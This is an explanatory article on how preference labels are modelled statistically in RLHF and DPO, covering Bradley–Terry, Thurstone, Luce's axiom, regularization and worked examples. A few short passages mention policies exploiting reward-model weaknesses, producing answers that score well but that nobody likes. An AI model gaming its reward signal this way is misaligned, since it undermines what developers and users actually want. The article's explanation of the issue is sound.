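# How preference data are modelled statistically, and what they can show about human intentions

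## What preference data are and how an AI is trained on them

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers to a prompt a person judged best. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, collect them because nobody can write down a rule that scores explanations for clarity or poems for charm, but most people can say which of two attempts they prefer. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, and each recorded judgment is a label. Developers use many thousands of labels to fit a statistical model that gives each answer a score, then train the AI to produce answers with high scores. How much the scores reveal about what the annotators wanted depends on assumptions made along the way.

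### One record

PRISM, released by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, is a public dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses one record from it as a running example. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and a recent source is worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

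Training uses only three things from this record: the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer. The label means only that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, not that it is correct, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject. One of the answers here happened to be right, but the label would still carry information if both were wrong. Many prompts have no right answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, for example, Lambert sets two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Developers turn to preferences because of questions like this.

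### Other ways of asking

A choice between two answers is the usual form, but annotators can record a judgment in several other ways, and each throws something away.

| Form | What the annotator records | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | "A over B" | The order | How strong the preference was; whether either answer was any good |
| Graded choice | A point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better" | The order and a rough strength | The absolute quality of both answers; annotators also differ in what they call "much" |
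| Choice with a tie option | A, B or "about the same" | The absence of a clear preference | Whether a tie means equally good, equally bad or "can't tell" |
| Ranking | An order over several answers | Every pairwise order at once (four answers give six pairs) | The size of the gaps |
| Pick one of several | The favourite | The winner | Any order among the rest |
| Rating | A mark for one answer, say 4 out of 5 | A level, so that two bad answers can both get a 1 | Differences within a mark; one annotator's 4 may be another's 3 |
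| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | A cheap reaction from everyday use | Degree, and any direct comparison |

Most of the extra detail in graded ratings is lost before training. In early work on the Claude models, Anthropic's researchers had annotators use an 8-point scale without a tie and then, as Lambert recounts, reduced each rating to a binary signal for the reward model. A mark on an 8-point scale can carry up to three bits of information, while "A over B" carries at most one. An annotator who found A far better than B therefore ends up with the same label as one who could barely separate the two but had to pick a side and chose A.

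Ratings are often turned into pairs too. UltraFeedback is a large dataset of AI-generated ratings. Its makers, and those of datasets derived from it, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one. Some methods learn directly from a thumbs up or down, but Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from the same course, reports that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

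### From label to score to policy

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the answer's score, also called its reward. Engineers usually make one from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that returns a single number. The network condenses the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and the new layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights, usually throughout the network, so that the preferred answer in a pair tends to score higher than the other. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability of choosing one answer over the other. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen, which makes it useful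 for training.

The AI under training is the policy. For any given prompt it is a probability distribution over possible answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. Training normally starts from a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers slightly more likely. The cycle then repeats without human annotators. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, the policy could learn to produce odd answers that score well but that nobody likes. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, τ, times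 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution over answers differs from the starting model's.

To see what that constant, τ, does, suppose the starting model gives the Zuma answer with probability 60% and the Ramaphosa answer with probability 40%, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher. The policy that does best after the penalty is subtracted multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by e^(2/τ). With τ = 1, the probability of that answer rises from 40% to 83%. With τ = 2 it rises only to 64%, and with τ = 0.5 it rises to 97%. The labels and scores are the same in all three cases, so an AI's confidence in an answer partly reflects the value of τ that an engineer chose.

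Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model or the loop. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring both against the starting model. The policy then doubles as its own reward model, because the change in an answer's probability serves as its score. In the example with τ = 1, the trained policy gives the Ramaphosa answer about 2.08 times as often as the starting model did, and the Zuma answer 0.28 times as often. The logarithm of 2.08/0.28 is 2, which matches the earlier gap in scores. DPO relies on the same assumption about how people choose as RLHF does, as Liu and colleagues stress, but stores the result in the policy instead of a separate reward model. It is simpler to run, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas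 RLHF can score the answers the policy is currently producing.

### The chain behind a label

The whole process forms a chain:

intention → judgment → label → score → policy

An intention is what a person wants an AI to do or bring about. An annotator compares two answers, judges which better serves that intention, and clicks on it. The click is recorded as the label. Engineers fit a model to the labels to score answers, then use the scores to train a policy. Only the label is an observation of the annotator, whose intention and judgment can't be observed directly. Anyone with access can inspect the scores and the policy, but engineers computed both from the labels, so they contain no more information about the annotator.

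The annotator in the South African record may have chosen the answer because they knew that Ramaphosa was president, because the caveat about checking a recent source seemed honest, or because the longer answer looked more thorough. Each of these reasons leads to the same click. An analyst who assumes that annotators check facts will conclude that people want correct answers, while one who assumes that they skim will conclude from the same record that people reward length. More records can help if they distinguish between these explanations, for instance by setting a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Even then, the analyst has to make assumptions about how a judgment becomes a choice, how often annotators click the wrong button and whether they all want the same thing.

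Those assumptions are the statistical model, and every statement about intentions depends on them. Under a different model, the same labels support a different conclusion about what people want. Liu and colleagues use one symbol for the learned score and another for the true utility, which is how much an answer is really worth to people and never appears in any dataset. Checking the reward model against fresh labels tests only whether it predicts clicks, not whether its scores match the true utility. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

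### A short history

Models of how judgment relates to choice are much older than AI. In 1927 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" for experiments in which people compared things two at a time, such as weights or samples of handwriting. Thurstone assumed that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. If two objects have similar typical values, people's judgments of which ranks higher will often vary, and the proportion of times one is ranked above the other indicates how far apart the values are. Two years later Thurstone was applying the method to attitudes, using pairs of statements about capital punishment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their own model of paired comparisons in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived the same form of model in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) from an assumption about choices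 among any number of options.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought comparisons into AI training with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues followed with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, made the method famous. The older statistical models usually scored a fixed list of items that had all been compared, but a reward model has to score any text that a policy might produce for any prompt. Liu and colleagues note that this makes it much harder to say how uncertain a score is.

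### Where preference data are used now

Much of the training done in 2026 needs no preference data. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the policy's output, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running code, and the policy earns a reward if the output passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, says that preference tuning shapes taste well but correctness poorly, and that developers often skip it for checkable reasoning and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

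NVIDIA publishes its training recipes in unusual detail. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards across 21 environments, from coding to safety. NVIDIA added a separate RLHF stage near the end to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. It also used the RLHF stage's reward model during the main stage. It had trained that model on HelpSteer3, its own public set of human preferences; on votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots; and on newly collected human judgments.

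Half a year later the company was still buying or gathering preference labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a model that the company trained mainly by RLHF on new preference data and then used to teach the final Super model. This teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round of teaching and 30% in the second, which focused on chat and vision. The company did not use an alignment teacher for the smaller Lightning model.

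The alternative for answers that no program can check is a rubric, a written list of criteria. An AI judge assesses the answer on each criterion and combines the results into a reward. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has taken this approach furthest. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced conventional reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model, which reasons about an answer before grading it. It reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which is evidence that a leading model can be trained with few human labels.

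Training that relies on rubrics or generative reward models often still depends on human preference data, which are used one step earlier to train the models that write the rubrics or judge the answers. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a method in which one model writes the rubric and another applies it, and both are rewarded for reproducing the order in which people ranked pairs of answers. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA prefers generative reward models to Bradley–Terry ones because they generalize better, but still trains them on human preference data. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company reports that more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that it built a larger reward model in response.

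Other teams use a reward model that someone else has already trained on preference judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) involves no new annotation, and its RLHF stage uses an open, off-the-shelf reward model. The team left instruction-following and agent prompts out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints.

The public knows little about the closed laboratories. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", a phrase that would cover labels from both people and AI judges. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how much of each the latest models use.

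## The formula that turns choices into scores

Reward models and DPO both rely on a formula for the probability that a person will choose one answer over another. Reward learning still usually starts from Thurstone's idea that a person's impressions fluctuate, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine many people's judgments.

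### Utility plus noise

In what economists call a random utility model, an annotator has a fixed utility for each answer, u_A for answer A and u_B for answer B. In each judgment, random noise raises or lowers each utility, and the annotator picks the answer with the larger total. The noise stands for whatever varies from one judgment to the next, such as attention, mood or a phrase that happens to please. It explains why someone who likes A better will sometimes choose B.

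The annotator chooses A when

u_A + noise_A > u_B + noise_B

or, rearranged, when noise_B − noise_A is smaller than the gap u_A − u_B. The probability of choosing A therefore depends only on the gap and on the distribution of the noise. With no gap it is 50%, and it climbs towards 100% as the gap widens. How fast it climbs depends on the noise.

Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two independent normal disturbances is also normal, with a spread √2 times as large. If each disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, then

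P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B)/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Thurstone regarded the bell curve as provisional. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes Thurstone's suggestion that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried".

The Bradley–Terry model comes from Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. To see where its formula comes from, imagine that each answer has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, on average e^u times an hour. Minus the logarithm of the wait for a clock's first ring equals the answer's utility plus Gumbel noise, so the answer with the larger total is the one whose clock rings first. If A's clock rings three times as often as B's, it will ring first three times in four. In general,

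P(A over B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the gap, and it is easiest to use as odds. The odds of choosing A are e raised to the gap, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. A gap of 1.10 means odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of choosing A.

Pairwise choices can't confirm that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott showed that other distributions give the same formula for pairs, and that the Gumbel becomes the only candidate once people also choose among three options. There is also little evidence for preferring Thurstone's formula or Bradley–Terry over the other. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* describes psychophysics and memory research as following Thurstone and machine learning as following Luce, mostly out of tradition. Bradley–Terry does have the practical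 advantage of needing no integral.

### Predicting a comparison nobody made

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. In the Bradley–Terry model the score gaps add, so the odds multiply. 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. In Thurstone's model, 75% corresponds to 0.674 on the standard bell curve. Doubling that gives 1.349, and 91% of the curve lies below it, so A should beat C 91% of the time. Yellott also considers exponential noise, which has a sharp lower limit and a long upper tail. With that noise, the predicted rate is 1 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 87.5%.

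The two observed rates are the same each time, so the differences between 87.5%, 90% and 91% come entirely from the assumed noise. A choice model is useful because it can fill in missing comparisons, since annotators can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers that a policy might produce. But the filled-in number is an assumption, which someone could check by asking people to compare A with C.

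A simple check of the Bradley–Terry model is to multiply the rates for three options in one direction (A over B, B over C, C over A), then in the other (B over A, C over B, A over C). The model requires the two products to be equal. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, both products are 0.056 (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90). If A beat C only 60% of the time, the products would be 0.225 and 0.038, and no set of scores could reproduce all three rates. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* extends the test to longer cycles and to choices among more than two options.

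Telling the formulas apart is much harder. Even if both 75% figures were exact, it would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C to shrink the standard error to half the difference between 90% and 91%. Preference datasets have far fewer labels for any one pair of answers. Yellott mentions a large body of pairwise data, published by Dawkins in 1969, that all three models fit very well. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) reports an experiment that did separate two related models. The judgments departed significantly from Luce's model but not from a Thurstone model with logistic noise. The experiment had two subjects, who sorted sounds into loudness categories, so it is weak evidence about people comparing answers.

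### How much consistency the formula demands

If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, one would expect A to usually beat C. Statisticians call this stochastic transitivity, and it has several versions, some stricter than others. The table shows how often A must beat C under each version if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

| Grade | Requirement for A against C | In this case |
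|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least even | 50% or more |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the two rates | 60% or more |
| Strong | At least the larger of the two rates | 75% or more |
| Linear | The rate implied by one set of scores and one noise curve | 82% under Bradley–Terry or Thurstone, 80% under exponential noise |

Each grade of transitivity implies the weaker ones. Weak transitivity is enough to rank answers, and when it fails, majority preferences can form a cycle. For the differences between scores to be meaningful, preferences must satisfy linear transitivity, which is a far stronger assumption about people.

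Counterexamples to the claim are easy to find. Let B be a copy of A with one typo added, and let C be a different answer that people choose over B half the time. Nearly everyone, say 95%, picks A over B, because the typo is the only difference between them. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A will beat C 95% of the time, and strong transitivity requires at least that. But one typo would rarely decide a choice between two quite different answers, so A might beat C only 52% of the time.

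The assumption that each answer gets its own independent noise fails here. A and B share nearly all their text, so an annotator in the mood for one is in the mood for the other, and little noise is left in the comparison between them. Random utility models can allow for this by letting similar options share noise. Bradley–Terry can't accommodate violations of strong transitivity, but one model with shared noise, devised by the economist Daniel McFadden, can, according to the Indiana University lecture slides *Random Utility Models*.

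### What a score can mean

The fitted scores stand in for the utilities, but only the differences between them affect the predicted choices. Adding 100 to every answer's score leaves those differences, and so the predictions, unchanged. The scale has no true zero point, so a score of 4 is not twice as good as a score of 2. Two terrible answers can have the same difference in score as two excellent ones.

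Scores can also be shifted separately for each prompt. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their labels would fit equally well if every answer about South African politics gained 5 points and every poem about a goldfish lost 5. A reward model will still give a poem and a factual answer scores that look comparable, but the labels don't determine which is higher. This doesn't affect the best policy under the penalty described earlier, because that policy's odds depend on score gaps between answers to the same prompt.

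The scores are measured in units of the noise. An annotator who sees a utility gap of 2 in favour of A, but judges with twice the standard noise, chooses A 73% of the time. So does an annotator who sees a gap of 1 and judges with standard noise. Bradley–Terry gives both a score gap of 1, and no number of further choices between A and B would distinguish the two annotators. *Multinomial logit*, a set of EPFL lecture slides, states the convention that the noise has the same scale for every option and every person, and that the analyst has to fix that scale.

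Strong preferences and consistent ones therefore look the same in the data. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a typo over an otherwise identical one with it, so the gap in scores is large even though few people care much about the typo. The difference between two pieces of medical advice might matter enormously to the patient, but if annotators struggle to tell which is right, the gap will be small. A policy trained on these scores gets more reward for removing the typo than for correcting the advice.

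Even the relative size of two score gaps depends on the formula. The table converts some win rates into gaps under each formula. Thurstone's gaps are in standard deviations of the noise in a single answer's score.

| A beats B | Odds | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 3.29 |
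| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 5.29 | 3.64 |

The columns use different units, so only proportions are worth comparing. Under Bradley–Terry the gap at 99% is 4.2 times the gap at 75%, and under Thurstone it is 3.4 times. Reading the gaps as amounts of value relies on an assumption about noise that pairwise labels can barely test. The assumption affects the trained model, because training weighs the scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving τ.

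### Luce's axiom and near-identical options

Luce derived the same formula from a rule about observable choices, without assuming noise. Luce's choice axiom holds that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B stays the same whatever else is on offer, a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each option has a positive weight v, and the probability of choosing A from any set is v_A divided by the sum of the weights in the set. With two options and v = e^u, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

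The axiom gives wrong predictions when two options are nearly the same. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine a chatbot guessing someone's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. If "feline" is added as a third option, all three have equal weight under Luce's axiom, and the share choosing "dog" falls to a third. In reality, dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

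Transport economists have the same puzzle with a car, a red bus and a blue bus, an example that the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attributes to McFadden. The cause is again independent noise, and the usual remedy is to group the buses so that they share some of their noise. In Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit*, where all three vehicles are equally attractive, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^r). The number r is 1 when the buses' noise is entirely separate and falls towards 0 as they become interchangeable, so the car's share rises from a third towards a half.

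Luce's axiom is more believable when every option has the same number of copies. In Yellott's example, a person choosing between coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to end up with coffee when offered the same number of identical cups of each. Yellott proved that, among random utility models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

With preference data, the danger appears when annotators choose from more than two answers. Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4, and assumed that a large majority of annotators prefer the fuller answers. A reward model trained on pairs correctly scored the fuller answers higher, but one trained on sets of one short answer and three fuller ones scored the short answers higher.

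For example, suppose 70% of people prefer a fuller answer to the short one and have no favourite among the three fuller versions. Each fuller answer then gets about 23% of the choices, while the short one gets 30%. Under Luce's axiom, the option people choose most often must have the highest score, so the short answer scores higher than each fuller one by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25. If the same people, with the same preferences, compared the short answer with just one fuller answer, the fuller answer would score higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce near-duplicates all the time, since a model can phrase one answer in many ways.

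### Rankings and ties

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, following Luce's axiom each time. Give A, B and C weights of 9, 3 and 1, which match the 75%, 75% and 90% of the earlier example. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is

9/(9 + 3 + 1) × 3/(3 + 1) = 0.52

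Separate comparisons can contradict each other in a way that a single ranking can't. If the annotator judged the same three pairs independently, noise alone would produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 11% of the time.

The model also depends on annotators ranking from the top down. With these weights, it gives the order B, A, C a probability of 21%. An annotator who instead eliminates the worst answer first, following the same kind of rule with the weights inverted, would produce that order with a probability of 17%. The finished ranking doesn't show which way the annotator worked.

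Bradley–Terry doesn't include ties as an outcome, so analysts must decide how to handle them. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. Discarding the ties leaves odds of 60 to 20 and a gap of 1.10. Halpern and colleagues mention another convention, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. This makes the odds 70 to 30 and reduces the gap to 0.85. A third option is to extend the random utility model by assuming that people declare a tie whenever the two totals are within a threshold of each other. With Bradley–Terry noise, a gap of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.49 reproduce all three counts. This version treats a tie as a failure to notice a difference, which doesn't cover the annotator who clicks "about the same" because both answers are useless.

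### Near certainty

Suppose 200 people compare A with B and 198 choose A. The win rate is 99% and the score gap is 4.60. If one more person had chosen A, the win rate would be 99.5% and the gap 5.29. That one vote widens the gap by about 0.7, which, with τ = 1, roughly doubles the odds of the trained policy giving A rather than B. Near an even split, going from 100 votes to 101 changes the gap by only 0.02. If all 200 people choose A, no finite gap fits the data.

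Comparisons that one option nearly always wins are a poor way to measure the difference between two scores. Slides from Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the information in one comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. This is 0.25 at a 50% win rate and 0.0099 at 99%, so it takes about 25 comparisons at 99% to measure the difference as precisely as one comparison at 50%.

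The uncertainty spreads to pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, analyses this effect. In its example, A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C only 2% of the time, and the data contain no comparison of A with C. Two training runs on these data produce slightly different rates for A over B, 99.99% and 98.01%. Under Bradley–Terry, the predicted rate for A over C is then 99.5% in the first run and 50% in the second. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.) When the rate for A over B is near 99%, a small change in it changes the predicted rate for A over C by about 22 times as much.

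B loses to almost anything, so a win over B doesn't show which of two good answers is better. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that in every smooth model based on score gaps, including Thurstone's, a small change in a near-certain win rate can cause a large change in another prediction. Suppose B beats C 2% of the time. If A's win rate against B rises from 99% to 99.5%, the predicted rate at which A beats C rises from 67% to 80% under Bradley–Terry and from 61% to 70% under Thurstone. The two formulas' predictions are therefore 6 to 10 percentage points apart, compared with one point in the earlier example.

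To test whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli made datasets of stated preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the records, the second was preferred to the third at a rate that varied from 0% to 100%, and no record compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on each dataset with DPO. Its preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. When they lowered the 99% to 50%, the preferences shifted more gradually. Some swings occurred where the theory didn't predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases or training difficulties were the cause. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern better than the exact formula.

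At least one real reward model often makes near-certain predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the annotator's choice a probability of 99% or more in 21% of pairs, and less than 5% in another 14%. The figures for an older, smaller model from OpenAssistant were 2% and 0.3%.

They then looked for a case where this could matter, and found one in a prompt asking for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. One answer was "Why do you want to know this?" NVIDIA's model preferred it to a long, harmful answer with 99.93% probability. Adding a sentence to the effect of "I'm not sure I want to tell you" lowered this to 98.20%, which looks like a negligible change. Against a shorter harmful answer, however, the same addition lowered the probability from 95% to 44%. Converted to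 scores, the drop was about 3.3 points. The reward model itself penalized the harmless sentence, and the Bradley–Terry formula made the drop hard to see when the other answer was very bad.

Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and keeping predictions for other pairs stable. They suggest accepting the instability in a model used only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and softening strong preferences in a general-purpose model. They also show that rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive by their measure, but cost more to collect. A direct comparison between two answers is the most informative label when the doubt is about those two.

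## Fitting the scores, and what they mean when the formula is wrong

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores that would have made the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

### The loss and its slope

Each label adds a penalty to a running total, the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −ln σ(s_winner − s_loser)

Here s is a score and σ is the logistic function, so σ(s_winner − s_loser) is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 2.30 when it is 10%. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore have the most influence on the scores.

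To reduce the total, an algorithm needs to know which way to move each score. For answer A, the direction is given by

A's observed wins − A's expected wins

where the expected wins are the model's probabilities for A, added up over every comparison that A took part in. If A won more often than its score implied, its score rises. At the best fit the two numbers are equal for every answer.

### Three answers by hand

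Suppose annotators compare three answers, with 15 labels for each pair.

| Pair | Observed wins | Wins expected by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 3 (80%) | 10 to 5 (67%) |
| B against C | 12 to 3 (80%) | 10 to 5 (67%) |
| A against C | 10 to 5 (67%) | 12 to 3 (80%) |

Each answer took part in 30 comparisons. A won 22 of them, B 15 and C 8. If all three scores start at zero, each answer's expected number of wins is 15, so A's score has to rise, C's has to fall and B's can stay at zero. A is 7 wins above half and C is 7 below, so A's lead over B must equal B's lead over C. If that lead is d, A's expected number of wins is 15σ(d) + 15σ(2d). Setting d = 0.5 gives 20.3 wins, too few, and d = 1 gives 24.2, too many. At d = 0.69 the sum is 10 + 12 = 22, so the fitted scores are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C.

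Most tables have no such symmetry, but the calculation is still easy to automate. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a rule that updates the "strength", e^s, of one answer at a time. If all the strengths start equal, three rounds of updates bring those of A, B and C to the ratio 3.99 : 2.00 : 1, compared with the exact ratio of 4 : 2 : 1.

The fitted model matches every answer's total, but its prediction for each pair is off by 13 percentage points. It makes A against C the most lopsided pair, when the annotators' choices made it the least lopsided. Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fit depends only on the totals. With so few labels, the mismatch could be due to chance, although chance would produce one this large only about 4% of the time. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would give exactly the same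 scores, but chance would then be an implausible explanation for the mismatch.

### Answers that never lose

If A had won all 30 of its comparisons, its expected wins would be below 30 at any finite score, so the algorithm would keep raising the score forever. It would likewise keep lowering the score of an answer that never wins. The same problem can affect groups of answers, because finite scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the answers into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. When this condition fails, some of the fitted probabilities may still be usable, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a procedure based on graph theory for completing the analysis.

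Preference data nearly always fail this condition. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that an answer typically appears in just one comparison, so it has either never lost or never won. That gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, but estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N. Sun and colleagues cite the Arena website as a far better case, with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots.

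The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme scores. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) compares three versions. Ridge regularization subtracts a constant, λ, times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. Pseudo-games add a fraction of a made-up win to each side of every pair. The phantom player is an imaginary opponent with a score of zero, against whom every answer gets a made-up win and a made-up loss. The table shows the results of applying each version to Glickman's example, in which A beats B five times out of five.

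| Treatment | Predicted chance that A beats B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Infinite |
| Pseudo-games, 0.1 win each | 98% | 3.93 |
| Pseudo-games, 1 win each | 86% | 1.79 |
| Phantom player, 1 win and 1 loss each | 90% | 2.20 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 89% | 2.13 |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the differences come from the analyst's choices. A penalty amounts to a belief held before seeing any labels. Newman derives the phantom-player version by assuming that an unknown competitor's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Glickman suggests choosing the size of the pseudo-games by asking how likely a competitor who has won a single game should be to win the next. An answer of 99% implies adding 1/98 of a win for each side, and an answer of 67% implies adding a full win for each. Analysts can also hold back some comparisons and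 pick the penalty that predicts them best, but Glickman warns that small or one-sided datasets may not contain enough information to settle the choice.

### When a network supplies the scores

A reward model computes each answer's score from its text rather than fitting a separate score for each answer. All answers share the same weights, so a label about one answer also changes the scores of similar answers. If only the last layer is trained, the score is a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues describe the fitting as logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features.

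The rule about wins then becomes a rule about features, so at the best fit, each feature's total over the chosen answers equals its expected total under the model. If one feature is length, the model's predicted choices will be exactly as long, on average, as the annotators' real choices, whether annotators liked length itself or something that long answers tend to contain.

Sharing weights doesn't remove the problem of infinite scores. With 4,096 features, a weighted sum can almost always match the labels on 4,000 pairs perfectly, even if the labels are coin tosses. Once the match is perfect, scaling up all the weights always reduces the loss. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that maximum likelihood can predict new comparisons very badly when there are about as many labels as features and the labels cover the features unevenly.

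Sun and colleagues prove that a network can recover the true score gaps as labels accumulate, if the true score varies smoothly with the features and Bradley–Terry is correct. Their bound on the error is larger when choices are close to certain.

### DPO's implicit score

DPO fits the same loss with a different source of scores. The derivation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), starts from the policy that does best in RLHF once the penalty for moving away from the starting model is subtracted. For an answer y with score s(y), that policy is

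π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(s(y)/τ) / Z

where π_ref is the starting model, also called the reference policy, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores, so it cancels:

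P(A over B) = σ(τ ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − τ ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

We can compute this probability from the two models alone. DPO puts it into the loss above and adjusts the policy directly. The term τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit score.

In the South African example with τ = 1, the implicit scores are 0.73 for the Ramaphosa answer and −1.27 for the Zuma answer. If the reward model's scores were 2 and 0, each implicit score is lower by ln Z, which is 1.27.

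Surprising labels also have the most influence in DPO, because each pair is weighted by the probability of the opposite label under the implicit scores. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

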